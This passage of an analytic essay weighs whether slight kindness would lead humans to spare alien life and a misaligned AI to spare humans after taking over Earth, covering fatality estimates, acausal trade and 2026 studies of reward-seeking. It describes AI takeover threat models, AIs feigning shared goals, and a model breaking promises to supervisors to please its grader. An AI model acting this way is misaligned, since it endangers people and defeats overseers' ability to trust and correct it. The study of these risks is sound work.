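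Christiano defines kindness as respecting the preferences of weak agents that happen to exist, and Habryka questioned nearly every part of that definition. He wasn't sure what it means for a rat to want something. He thought someone trying to be kind to rats might, after enough thought, end up caring about an ideal rat that was not much like any living one. He also saw no obvious reason to favour the minds that happened to be alive in 2022 over other minds that could exist. He thought it more likely than not that, after enough reflection, he would stop giving existing minds any special consideration.

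He compared this to the idea of having one continuous stream of consciousness. People care about that, but the idea would no longer have a clear meaning if they could copy themselves and edit their memories. He thought kindness could lose its clear meaning in thousands of ways, and he wouldn't be surprised if he and other humans ended up disagreeing about it. One participant in the same exchange already felt obliged to respect what they called the artistic intent of bacterial genomes, and wanted all bacteria to become vegan while eating something equivalent to their old food.

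Habryka's main illustration was a person from a pre-modern society who hears about the future and finds it odd that people there will do nothing for the gods in the sky or the spirits that make plants grow. Modern people no longer think of the world in terms of gods, and they don't feel that this has made them harsh. Habryka expected our descendants to look back on many of our concerns for other beings in the same way.

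One weakness of the comparison is that most people who stopped sacrificing to the sky gods did so because they no longer believed in them, whereas reflection won't show that an alien civilization doesn't exist. Reflection might show that alien microbes want nothing, but few people think they want anything.

Habryka could reply that people still remember the gods, and that this is the more worrying part of the comparison. He said he finds them pretty cool. Greece has spent decades restoring the Parthenon, a temple to Athena, for visitors who don't worship her. If concern for aliens changed in the same way, our descendants might keep a beautiful record of them but still use their star.

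### Would people really think their way there?

Christiano answered that this was now a claim about what humans would want if they thought for long enough, rather than an argument about AI. He doubted that people would eliminate 99% of their kindness to existing creatures, and expected most ordinary people to doubt it too.

A kindness share of a millionth might be enough even if reflection removed 99% of it. The remaining 10⁻⁸ would still be over 200 times the share needed to leave microbes their sunlight, if one system in ten has them. Reflection would have to remove more than 99.995% to leave too little. But Habryka was describing a change in what people care about, which could take the share for existing beings straight to zero.

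Greenblatt thought Habryka's view implied that humans, on reflection, would cause human extinction to use the resources for something else, and he found this implausible. He could imagine wanting to end some copies of himself if there were a better use for the computers they ran on, but partly because he would agree to it. He didn't expect to want to end the lives of people who objected, and he thought most humans and most aliens would feel the same.

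Habryka replied that Greenblatt was still relying on an ordinary notion of preferences, and that this notion might not hold up either. He granted that people would approve of wherever their own reflection led, but thought they might be appalled by where it led somebody else.

Greenblatt added that people will probably make deals and binding promises before they finish reflecting. He thought this was probably unwise, but it could help the aliens. If people write their current, half-considered sympathies into a treaty or a ship's instructions, those sympathies can keep their influence after people no longer hold them.

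### Existing beings and better ones

Total utilitarianism is the clearest example of a view that could lead to the result Habryka expected. Under this view, the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being across everyone who ever lives. It doesn't matter whether that well-being belongs to people who exist now or to people created in their place.

Suppose ten billion aliens live on a planet that receives as much sunlight as Earth, about 2 × 10¹⁷ watts. If computers could run happy minds on 20 watts each, about what a human brain uses, the planet's sunlight would support 10¹⁶ of them, a million for every alien. Even if each new mind had only a thousandth of an alien's well-being, replacing the aliens would multiply total well-being by a thousand, so their deaths would count as only a small loss in this sum.

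A total utilitarian might still spare the aliens for other reasons, such as keeping a promise that others rely on, or doubt about whether the theory is true. People have also drawn different conclusions from how the theory treats killing. In *Practical Ethics* (1979), the philosopher Peter Singer accepted that animals with no sense of their own future could be replaced with others that were just as happy, but argued that this doesn't apply to self-aware beings who want to go on living. His view would protect an alien civilization but not its livestock.

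Other theories never lead to replacement. According to person-affecting views, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, so it is not worse if the happy minds never exist. Someone who accepts a side constraint against killing can agree that the new minds would be better off and still refuse to kill to make room for them.

Few people seem to accept total utilitarianism now. When David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed philosophers in 2020, about 31% accepted or leaned towards consequentialism, the broader family of theories that judge actions by their results. Only 22% would push a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley from killing five others. Presumably even fewer would support replacing a whole species.

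Ordinary people's views are less reassuring. In nine experiments with 5,776 participants, Lucius Caviola and colleagues (2022) found that people think it good to create new happy people, as a total utilitarian would. Participants cared about both the average and the total well-being of a population, and they gave more weight to the total when prompted to reflect. They thought about imaginary populations for only a few minutes, and they weren't asked whether they would kill anyone to raise the total. But the result suggests that reflection can push people in the direction Habryka described.

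Forethought expects reflection to produce only very limited kinds of moral convergence. One reason is that people with very different worldviews already agree that health, wealth and autonomy are good, and many of their moral disagreements come from disagreements about facts. If this is right, some people will become total utilitarians, but many won't.

Aliens are much safer from a civilization in which only some people are total utilitarians than from one in which everyone is, because the others can offer the utilitarians empty systems in exchange for inhabited ones. Total utilitarians would accept empty systems of the same size, and might even prefer them, since nobody has to die. If a tenth of the population held this view and one system in a million had life, the rest could protect every inhabited world in the utilitarians' share by swapping a ten-millionth of all the stars.

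Reflection can also widen people's concern. In 2022, after a review of more than 300 scientific studies, Britain recognised octopuses, crabs and lobsters as sentient in law, although it did not ban boiling lobsters alive. People who learned more about an alien species might likewise come to care more about it.

### Choosing how to change

One participant in the exchange thought Habryka had overlooked that people have some control over how they reflect. If agents can predict that a way of thinking will lead to something that horrifies them, they won't follow it. An AI with even a little kindness would therefore try to improve itself in ways that kept it recognisably kind. In a familiar thought experiment that makes the same point, Gandhi is offered a pill that would make him want to kill people. He would refuse it, because he doesn't want people to die and can predict that he would kill them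 after taking it.

Another participant objected to Habryka's picture of kindness under extreme optimization, arguing that nice people go about their lives nicely rather than searching for whatever scores highest on some measure of niceness. Their niceness also affects how they revise their ideas. A nice person who found the concept of a preference confusing might look for a better one, but would be suspicious of any that made it fine to kill their neighbours.

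This works best against changes people can foresee. Gandhi might take a pill that made him 1% less opposed to killing if it had some other benefit, and might then be slightly more willing to take the next one. If each revision of a civilization's values removed 1% of a kindness share that began at a millionth, about 1,000 revisions would bring it below the 4.5 × 10⁻¹¹ needed to leave common microbes their sunlight. A civilization that revised its values once every million years would fall below that level in about a billion years.

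The strength of the concern matters too, because people guard their deepest commitments but may not notice when they lose a slight one. To protect a slight concern, they could write it down before they began reflecting and check every revision of their values against it. This would take very little effort, as long as they thought of it while they still cared.

People who are unsure what they will conclude after long reflection also have a reason to leave living worlds alone in the meantime, because they can still use a spared planet later but can't bring back the inhabitants of one they have used. Waiting a million years to use one star system is a small loss to a civilization with 10²¹ others, unless it is competing with someone for that system.

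## Would a slightly kind misaligned AI spare humans for the same reason?

Christiano worked out much of this argument with humans in the aliens' place. Suppose a misaligned AI takes over the Earth. It can then do what it likes with eight billion people who cannot reward or punish it, and it would gain very little by killing them. Christiano thinks a trace of kindness might be enough to save them. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the AI to have no kindness, or kindness that does people no good.

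None of them thinks that human survival would make a takeover acceptable. Christiano estimated about a 50% chance that a takeover would kill billions, and thought handing over the world would probably be a mistake even if it didn't.

### One part in a trillion

Christiano understood Yudkowsky and Soares to be about 90% sure that an AI would give less than a trillionth of its resources to weak agents. He found that confidence odd because humans are the only smart minds anyone has observed, and he thinks they would give more than a millionth. By that estimate, an AI that gave less than a trillionth would be at least a million times less kind than humans.

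One possible objection is that humans only ask whether an AI will be kind because they are kind themselves. In the same way, they would be foolish to conclude that an AI will probably like art because humans do, since they only thought to ask about art because they like it. Christiano thinks kindness is different, because any species about to build a powerful AI will wonder whether the AI will kill it, even if the species is quite unkind. Humans would have asked the question however they turned out, so their own case is a fair sample of one.

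Humans are still a sample of one evolved animal, and an AI comes from a different process. In Soares's restatement, the reasoning starts with about a 50% chance that the next mind will be kind, then perhaps lowers it to 10% to allow for whatever seems peculiar to humans, but not to 0.1%. Much of the dispute is about how far to lower that estimate.

Christiano's other reason is that messy values give kindness many chances to appear. If a mind has *N* separate desires, and each has a probability *p* of being kind, the chance that at least one of them is kind is

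1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

If each desire has a one-in-a-million chance (*p*) of being kind, a mind with a thousand desires has only a 0.1% chance of any kindness, while a mind with ten million has a 99.995% chance. These figures hold only if the desires are independent. An AI's desires would all come from the same training, and if that training tends not to produce kindness, having more desires adds little to the chance of it.

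A mind with that many slight desires would also have slight desires to do other things with people. The commenter who wrote about peaches suggested that an AI might want to make the Earth as beautiful or as law-abiding as possible, or to create lots of rewarding work for a personal assistant. Greenblatt replied that he had allowed for motives like these, and that an AI could do something that destroyed the Earth and still keep people alive using fairly few resources.

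### Why humans are kind

Yudkowsky thinks human kindness came from a series of accidents, which Christiano summarised as a list of about ten. Early humans needed to trade favours but weren't clever enough to keep exact accounts of favours and family ties. They were usually allied with the people around them, and they used empathy to predict one another. They came to believe in religions and in objective moral truths, for reasons that could easily have been different. Evolution also changed them little once they were clever enough to see for themselves when kindness benefited them. He concludes that other evolved species would seldom turn out the same way, and AIs practically never.

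He and Soares tell the story at more length in *Human Values Are Contingent*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They suggest that our ancestors predicted each other by pretending to be each other, which was easy because their brains all worked alike. This pretending wasn't fully separate from their own feelings, so people wince when a rock lands on someone else's toe. An AI doesn't have a body or brain like ours, so it has to learn about people from scratch. Soares had argued similarly in *Niceness is unnatural* that there are many ways to do what niceness did for our ancestors without being nice.

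Even other evolved species might not have developed kindness. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine aliens who were good at arithmetic before they began living in large groups. Such aliens might know that one individual shares 50% of their ancestry and another 12.5%, and so never develop a general goodwill that could extend to strangers. Yudkowsky and Soares would be saddened, but not shocked, if only 1% of alien species cared about outsiders. They still think kindness is much more likely in an alien society than in an AI.

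Christiano thought the list supported the opposite conclusion. If a single strange accident had made humans kind, their kindness might well be a fluke. But if ten separate factors each added some kindness, other species would probably have several of them, or similar ones, and the differences would tend to average out.

He is right if each cause can produce some kindness on its own, but not if the causes work only together. Suppose another species has an even chance of having each of the ten causes. If any one is enough to produce a little kindness, 99.9% of species will have some, compared with only 0.1% if all ten are required. The first case is more plausible because Christiano's argument requires only a trace of kindness, and empathy without religion would presumably still produce some.

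This gives more reason to expect kindness from aliens than from AIs, because an AI has no family or tribe and lacks most of the causes on the list. Christiano proposed other causes for AIs: they are rewarded for being kind to humans during training, they learn to imitate people who are known to be kind, and everyone expects them to seem kind. He thought these considerations could leave the odds at about 50% or somewhat lower, but that a figure near zero "seems like a joke." One participant who had expected kindness to be rare among aliens said the reply raised their estimate for aliens, but not for AIs.

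Christiano was impressed by one difference on Yudkowsky's list, which was that evolution shaped humans while they were still fairly stupid, whereas developers keep training an AI as it gets smarter. He thought this would matter only if kindness was a disadvantage in training, but he agreed that an AI would eventually stop being kind if the disadvantage was serious and training went on long enough.

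### Caring in the wrong way

Yudkowsky and Soares also deny that a trace of kindness would help. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page of the supplement, they grant for the sake of argument that an AI might come to want "free people getting what they want". The AI would have countless other desires but would still spend a millionth or a billionth of the universe on this one.

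Yudkowsky and Soares expect the AI's other preferences to distort any preference it has for preserving humans. People who want to preserve nature might still get rid of mosquitoes that kill children, or give an anaesthetic to animals that parasites are eating alive. An AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to change some things about them too, and Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that the result would be good.

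The preference could also go wrong without interference from the AI's other preferences. The AI might grant every wish within a small budget, so humanity would end if anyone wished for it. It might decide that nearly all life forms count equally as people, and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations, not predictions. They argue that an AI could care about humans a tiny bit in a great many ways, very few of which lead to a wonderful future.

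A wonderful future is much harder to achieve than survival, though. Christiano argued only that the AI would avoid doing things that people consider as bad as death. An AI that kept people on a small habitable world and never let them leave would be a terrible disappointment, but it would have spared them. During the exchange about friendship, Soares moved slightly in this direction. He came to think it somewhat more likely that an AI would keep people and warp them into something it preferred. He estimated the probability of this as at least about one in a thousand.

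A participant in the 2024 debate argued that human kindness works as well as it does because, over thousands of years, people complained about the clumsy care they received and often had the power to make the carers listen. Nobody will be able to make an AI that has taken over listen. The participant therefore expected an AI to care about humans at best the way humans care about animals or foreign cultures.

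The same would be true of aliens under human control, since they couldn't push back either. Human settlers would at least have habits that humans learned by correcting one another, such as asking before helping. They would still have to learn what a particular alien species can't stand, with little of the feedback that taught people how to treat each other.

### Greenblatt's numbers

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which he calls low-effort and very speculative, Greenblatt estimates how many people would die if misaligned AIs seized effectively all the power. If that happens, he expects about half of the people then alive to die, and gives human extinction a 25% chance. He counts it as death if an AI changes someone, without their informed consent, in a way they would find as bad as dying.

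| Cause | Chance that many people die | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% |
| An AI that actively wants people dead or transformed | 8% | 4% |
| The takeover itself | Not given, but about 25% of people die on average | 5% |

The last row also assumes that industrial expansion hasn't already killed everyone.

The argument from slight kindness applies mainly to the first row. An AI that covers the Earth in factories would kill people as a by-product, for instance by boiling the oceans, and even a small wish to avoid killing them might stop it. Greenblatt thought it about 85% likely that AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive. If they do, he gave about a 20% chance that the motive wouldn't be enough, because the AIs are in a hurry, are racing each other, or never get around to acting on it. Together, these estimates give about a 70%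 chance that a small motive exists and is enough. He then adjusted for other possibilities, including a 30% chance that the motive is strong enough for the AIs to spend more than a thousandth of their resources on it.

The 85% covers both kindness and trade, since other civilizations might offer AIs something in return for sparing people. Asked for the split, Greenblatt said "maybe 60% trade, 40% intrinsic". In one comment, he thought kindness and trade were each more than 50% likely to be enough of a motive. In another, written after more reflection, he gave a 35% chance that AIs would intrinsically care enough to spend over a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping people alive. He gave trade a 75% chance of making them spend that much if they care about such trades and nobody offers more for a different outcome.

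He also became less optimistic about industrial expansion, and now thought there was perhaps a 35% chance that it would kill more than half of all people or do something as bad to them. His estimate of the chance of something like extinction stayed at 25%.

Another commenter shared many of Greenblatt's intuitions but couldn't put the chance that an AI would care "even a little bit" above 10 to 15%, even including trade, and gave only about 1% to preferences acquired in training. The commenter argued that an AI's care for people would survive superintelligence only if alignment had gone very well, in which case there would have been no takeover.

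Greenblatt answered a similar complaint by arguing that a slight preference for respecting what existing beings want could arise by default, as it did in humans, even if developers worked on alignment only as far as it made commercial sense. But other goals could outweigh a slight preference, so an AI that had it could still take over.

### The price of a delay

An AI that takes over the Earth would have to build its first factories and probes here, and protecting people in the meantime would slow it down. Greenblatt thinks this delay is most of what the AI would give up by keeping people alive, rather than the land or sunlight they use. The AI could expand at full speed until it was able to build shelters, pause while it moved everyone in, and then carry on. He guesses that this would delay it by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He thinks keeping the Earth itself in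 good condition would delay it by less than three years, and probably by less than one.

He puts the loss at well under a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually have. This is consistent with the earlier figures, in which each year of delay loses about four of 20 billion galaxies, or two ten-billionths of the total. The table shows how long an AI would wait if it were willing to give up a fixed share of the total.

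| Share the AI would give up | Longest delay it would accept |
|---|---|
| A trillionth | 2 days |
| A ten-billionth | 6 months |
| A billionth | 5 years |
| A millionth | 5,000 years |

So a trillionth, the level Christiano thought AIs could easily reach, probably isn't enough to move eight billion people into shelters. Christiano seems to have seen this, since he said he didn't think humans had to die at a billionth, but that at a trillionth it mattered whether a stored copy of someone's brain counts as survival. Greenblatt also thinks scanning people might take about a trillionth of the AI's resources, but he later said it would involve a similar delay, since the AI would have to round everybody up for that too.

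The objection about slight caring also applies here, since a billionth of the reachable galaxies is still 20 galaxies. One commenter accepted Greenblatt's percentage but still thought the loss was very large, because so many galaxies would move out of reach. The commenter who gave odds of 10 to 15% imagined an AI that counts killing a person as a loss of 1 and using a star as a gain of 1,000. Killing eight billion people would then be as bad as losing eight million stars, so the commenter supposed that this AI would slow its expansion to save them. But each year of delay would lose four galaxies, which contain at least 200 billion stars by Ord's count, so the AI would lose eight million stars in about 20 minutes.

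Settlers who find aliens rarely face this problem. They already have factories in other systems, and going around one inhabited star hardly slows their expansion. An early settler at the front of a race might be an exception. But an AI has only one Earth to spare, whereas if microbes are common, settlers who wanted to leave them whole systems might have to give up a tenth of everything.

### Before the AI has won

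People may also be dangerous to the AI while it is still taking over, because they can bomb its data centres or build a rival. One commenter thought that if humans go extinct, by far the most likely reason is that killing them makes a takeover easier, since an AI only a little smarter than humanity would have to worry about a counter-attack. Another worried that an AI could start a nuclear war and rebuild with robots afterwards.

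Greenblatt answered that a large nuclear war would probably kill less than a quarter of the population, and that human coups are surprisingly bloodless. Others objected that coup leaders want a population to rule, whereas an AI with enough robots doesn't. Greenblatt also pointed out that killing fewer people could help the AI keep human allies for a while. But he doesn't expect slight kindness to make much difference here, because an AI that would give up a billionth of the universe to spare people won't accept even a 1% higher risk of losing all of it.

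A misaligned AI would have to defeat humans before it could own anything, but human settlers who already own the surrounding stars don't have to defeat a one-planet alien civilization. This makes the aliens safer than humans would be during an AI takeover.

### Buying lives from a distance

An AI with no kindness might still spare people if somebody paid it to. The simplest case would be an alien civilization that likes humans and meets the AI later. But these aliens might be satisfied with stored brain scans, which would be easier to keep than a living population. A commenter pointed out that the AI could sell scans to almost anyone, including aliens who only want people for a zoo. Greenblatt replied that it would be surprising if the highest bidder wanted something that people consider about as bad as death.

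Acausal trade doesn't require the parties to meet. Suppose that in distant regions, or in other branches of a quantum multiverse, people solved alignment and now own billions of galaxies. They can work out that misaligned AIs exist elsewhere, and roughly what those AIs want. They decide to make some of what an AI wants, such as paperclips, if they predict that it has spared its humans. An AI in our region works out that they would do this, and spares us so that they will correctly predict that it did.

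A rough calculation shows why a small payment might be enough. Let *q* be the fraction of worlds in which people keep control, *t* the share of their resources they spend on rescues, and *c* the share each AI gives up by sparing its humans. If resources are worth the same everywhere, the rescuers can afford to compensate every AI when

*q* × *t* ≥ (1 − *q*) × *c*.

If the rescuers use a millionth of their resources and sparing people delays the AI by a month, *q* needs to be only about one in 60,000. Habryka found this argument stronger than the one from kindness, but noted that it depends on people having some chance of solving alignment, since otherwise there would be no rescuers.

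The AI also has to care about paperclips it will never see, and reason in a way that lets such a bargain influence its decisions. For AIs that don't reason this way, Greenblatt mentions that the rescuers could instead run many simulations of AIs deciding whether to kill their makers, and reward the ones that spare them. An AI that couldn't tell whether it was in one of these simulations would have an ordinary selfish reason to be careful.

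Greenblatt thinks it plausible that nearly all of the rescuers would have better uses for their resources, but he adds that it would be enough if a tiny fraction of them spent a non-trivial share on the rescue. Trade could also be dangerous, because someone could pay an AI to harm people as a threat against those who care about them.

In principle, trade could protect aliens from humans in the same way. A species that is weak where we find it may have grown powerful elsewhere, and its relatives there could reward humans who leave it alone. This offer would appeal most to people with linear values who count good things wherever they are. Slight kindness is least likely to restrain these people, so trade could help where the original argument is weakest.

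I don't expect it to do much, however. Most people would find it very odd to leave a star alone in return for a payment they can never receive or check. Microbes also have no powerful relatives who would pay to save them. And the settlers might have to give up a tenth of everything, which is six billion times as much as an AI loses by waiting a month. If so, buyers who spend a millionth of their own wealth could afford to rescue very few worlds.

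Reputation is a more ordinary version of the same idea. An AI that expects to meet other civilizations might keep its makers alive to show that it can be trusted with the weak, and humans might spare aliens for the same reason. The forum writer who proposed this for AIs conceded that it is hard to tell from far away whether a weak species is flourishing or only appears to be.

### What training does to small values

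Participants in the 2024 debate thought much of the disagreement arose because people had different kinds of misalignment in mind. If training gives an AI a distorted version of what its developers wanted, the AI may keep some concern for people. If the AI only pretends to share their goals and its real goals are more or less arbitrary, there is no reason to expect it to care about people.

Research from 2026 has begun to show how training changes traits that nobody meant to change. It concerns reinforcement learning, in which an AI produces many answers and a grader scores them, so that answers like the best ones become more common. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, showed that the Price equation from evolutionary biology describes what happens to the other traits. If *T* is the average level of a trait in the AI's answers, one step of training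 changes it by

Δ*T* = Cov(*ω*, *s*),

where *s* is how strongly an answer shows the trait and *ω* is the factor by which training changes that answer's probability. Suppose each answer either shows kindness or doesn't. If kind answers lose 1% of their probability at every step, kindness halves in about 69 steps. If they neither gain nor lose on average, kindness stays where it is.

This supports Christiano's claim that what matters is whether kindness is a disadvantage in training. It also suggests that training can't select for or against a very small wish. In a simulation with 8,192 possible question-and-answer pairs, Soubki and colleagues found that training could not increase or decrease a trait that no answer showed. A wish to give people a trillionth of the universe would never affect an answer to a programming problem, so the grader would have nothing to reward or punish. The wish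 could still fade by accident, because training also changes a model's internal workings.

Their experiment with a real language model is less encouraging. They trained a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded it only for correct answers, but each question came with a hint from a user. When the hints were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong hint in the tests. It had learned to follow hints instead of doing the arithmetic, because that was easier and had often worked. If training for kindness goes the same way, an AI might learn to do whatever pleased people in training, which is the sort of near miss that Yudkowsky and Soares worry about.

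Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for a near miss of this kind in OpenAI's o3 model. They took versions from early and late in a training run without safety training, then trained copies of each on invented documents. For some copies, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing a task by any means and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. For the others, the documents reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish the task.

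The early version broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader wanted the task done, and 24% when it believed the grader wanted honesty. For the late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78 over the run. The late version also sided more with the grader across 14 coding tests, although the size of the trend varied by test.

This weakens one of Christiano's reasons for hope, which is that AIs learn in a setting that rewards kindness to humans. An AI can get the same reward by working out what the grader likes, without caring about humans. A kind AI and one that only wanted the reward would behave identically for as long as the grader rewarded kindness. After a takeover, there would be no grader, or the AI would control it, and an AI that had only wanted the reward would have no further use for people.

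The study doesn't rule out that such an AI has some kindness left. It compares strong motives, with about 300 trials per result, so it couldn't detect a motive that changed one choice in a thousand. A model can care mostly about its grader and still give a billionth of its concern to others.

Two simple mathematical models suggest when training is likely to favor pleasing the grader over kindness. In the one described in *Physics of RL*, more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, and enough variety makes it dominant even in an AI that starts with very little tendency to think about reward. This makes sense, because thinking about the grader helps with every task, while kindness helps with only some. In the other, from Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, strategies that an AI tries early tend to get further ahead, so what it eventually learns can depend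 on what it was inclined to do at the start.

That gives some weight to a point several participants made in 2024. Language models first learn from human writing, which roughly reflects how kind humans are, and developers then train them to be helpful. One participant expected an AI built this way to be about as kind as a human by default. But Soares thought a model's ability to predict how a caring person sounds is poor evidence that the model cares.

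Better measurements may settle some of this. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, proposes a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more or less common. It mainly covers misaligned traits, but the same method could show whether a company's training rewards or punishes small acts of consideration for beings who can't return them.

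### Two cases compared

The table goes through the six premises for both cases.

| Premise | Humans sparing aliens | A misaligned AI sparing humans |
|---|---|---|
| Sparing takes a tiny share | Depends on how common life is and how much people leave to it | Probably under a billionth, nearly all of it delay |
| The kindness share is larger | People already give far more than a millionth to others | Conjecture, with estimates from about 1% to over 50% |
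| Caring turns into spending | Most people seem to have diminishing returns or rules against killing | Unknown, and linear values would be fatal |
| The decision lets the concern count | A minority may have to bargain with everyone else | One AI may decide alone, or several may race |
| Those who care leave the weak alone | They may send missionaries and doctors | It may edit people or store them |
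| The concern lasts | It has to outlast billions of years of travel and reflection | It has to survive the AI's changes to itself, but the most dangerous period is short |

The second row makes the largest difference. Human kindness may be limited, but it exists and economists can measure some of it, whereas people are estimating whether AIs would have any at all.

A slight wish to spare others could more easily be enough in the AI case, for two reasons. If a single AI takes over, its wish doesn't have to win a vote or outbid anyone. The wish also has less time to disappear before it matters, whereas aliens might have to wait five billion years for human ships to arrive. Greenblatt expects the dangerous delay to last less than a year, or three at most, and he thinks that once people are safely housed, permanently giving them a whole star would take negligibly more resources. A patient AI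 that cared slightly at the right moment could therefore do most of what was needed before it had thought for very long.

Someone can accept the argument about aliens without accepting the one about AI. They might believe that empathy, religion and ten thousand years of moral argument would lead humans to spare aliens, but not expect anything similar to influence a machine. Soares thinks humans inherited their concern for all sorts of minds and that other minds needn't share it, though he also doubts that humans would simply leave aliens alone.

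It is harder to believe that an AI would spare humans if you doubt that humans would spare aliens. Christiano's main evidence that an AI might be kind is that humans are, and they are the only observed example. Anyone who thinks humans would wipe out a harmless species to gain a trillionth more resources can't use that evidence. They could still hope that trade would save people, but trade needs a buyer who cares, and the most likely buyers are humans who did better elsewhere. Greenblatt accepts that he would lower his estimates for both trade and kindness if he came to think that humans, on reflection, wouldn't bother to rescue other humans.

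A person could also accept the argument about AI but reject the one about aliens because sparing aliens might require a much larger sacrifice. Keeping one planet's people alive might take a month, while leaving every living world its own star might mean giving up a tenth of the universe. No one has suggested that slight kindness, in humans or AIs, would extend that far.
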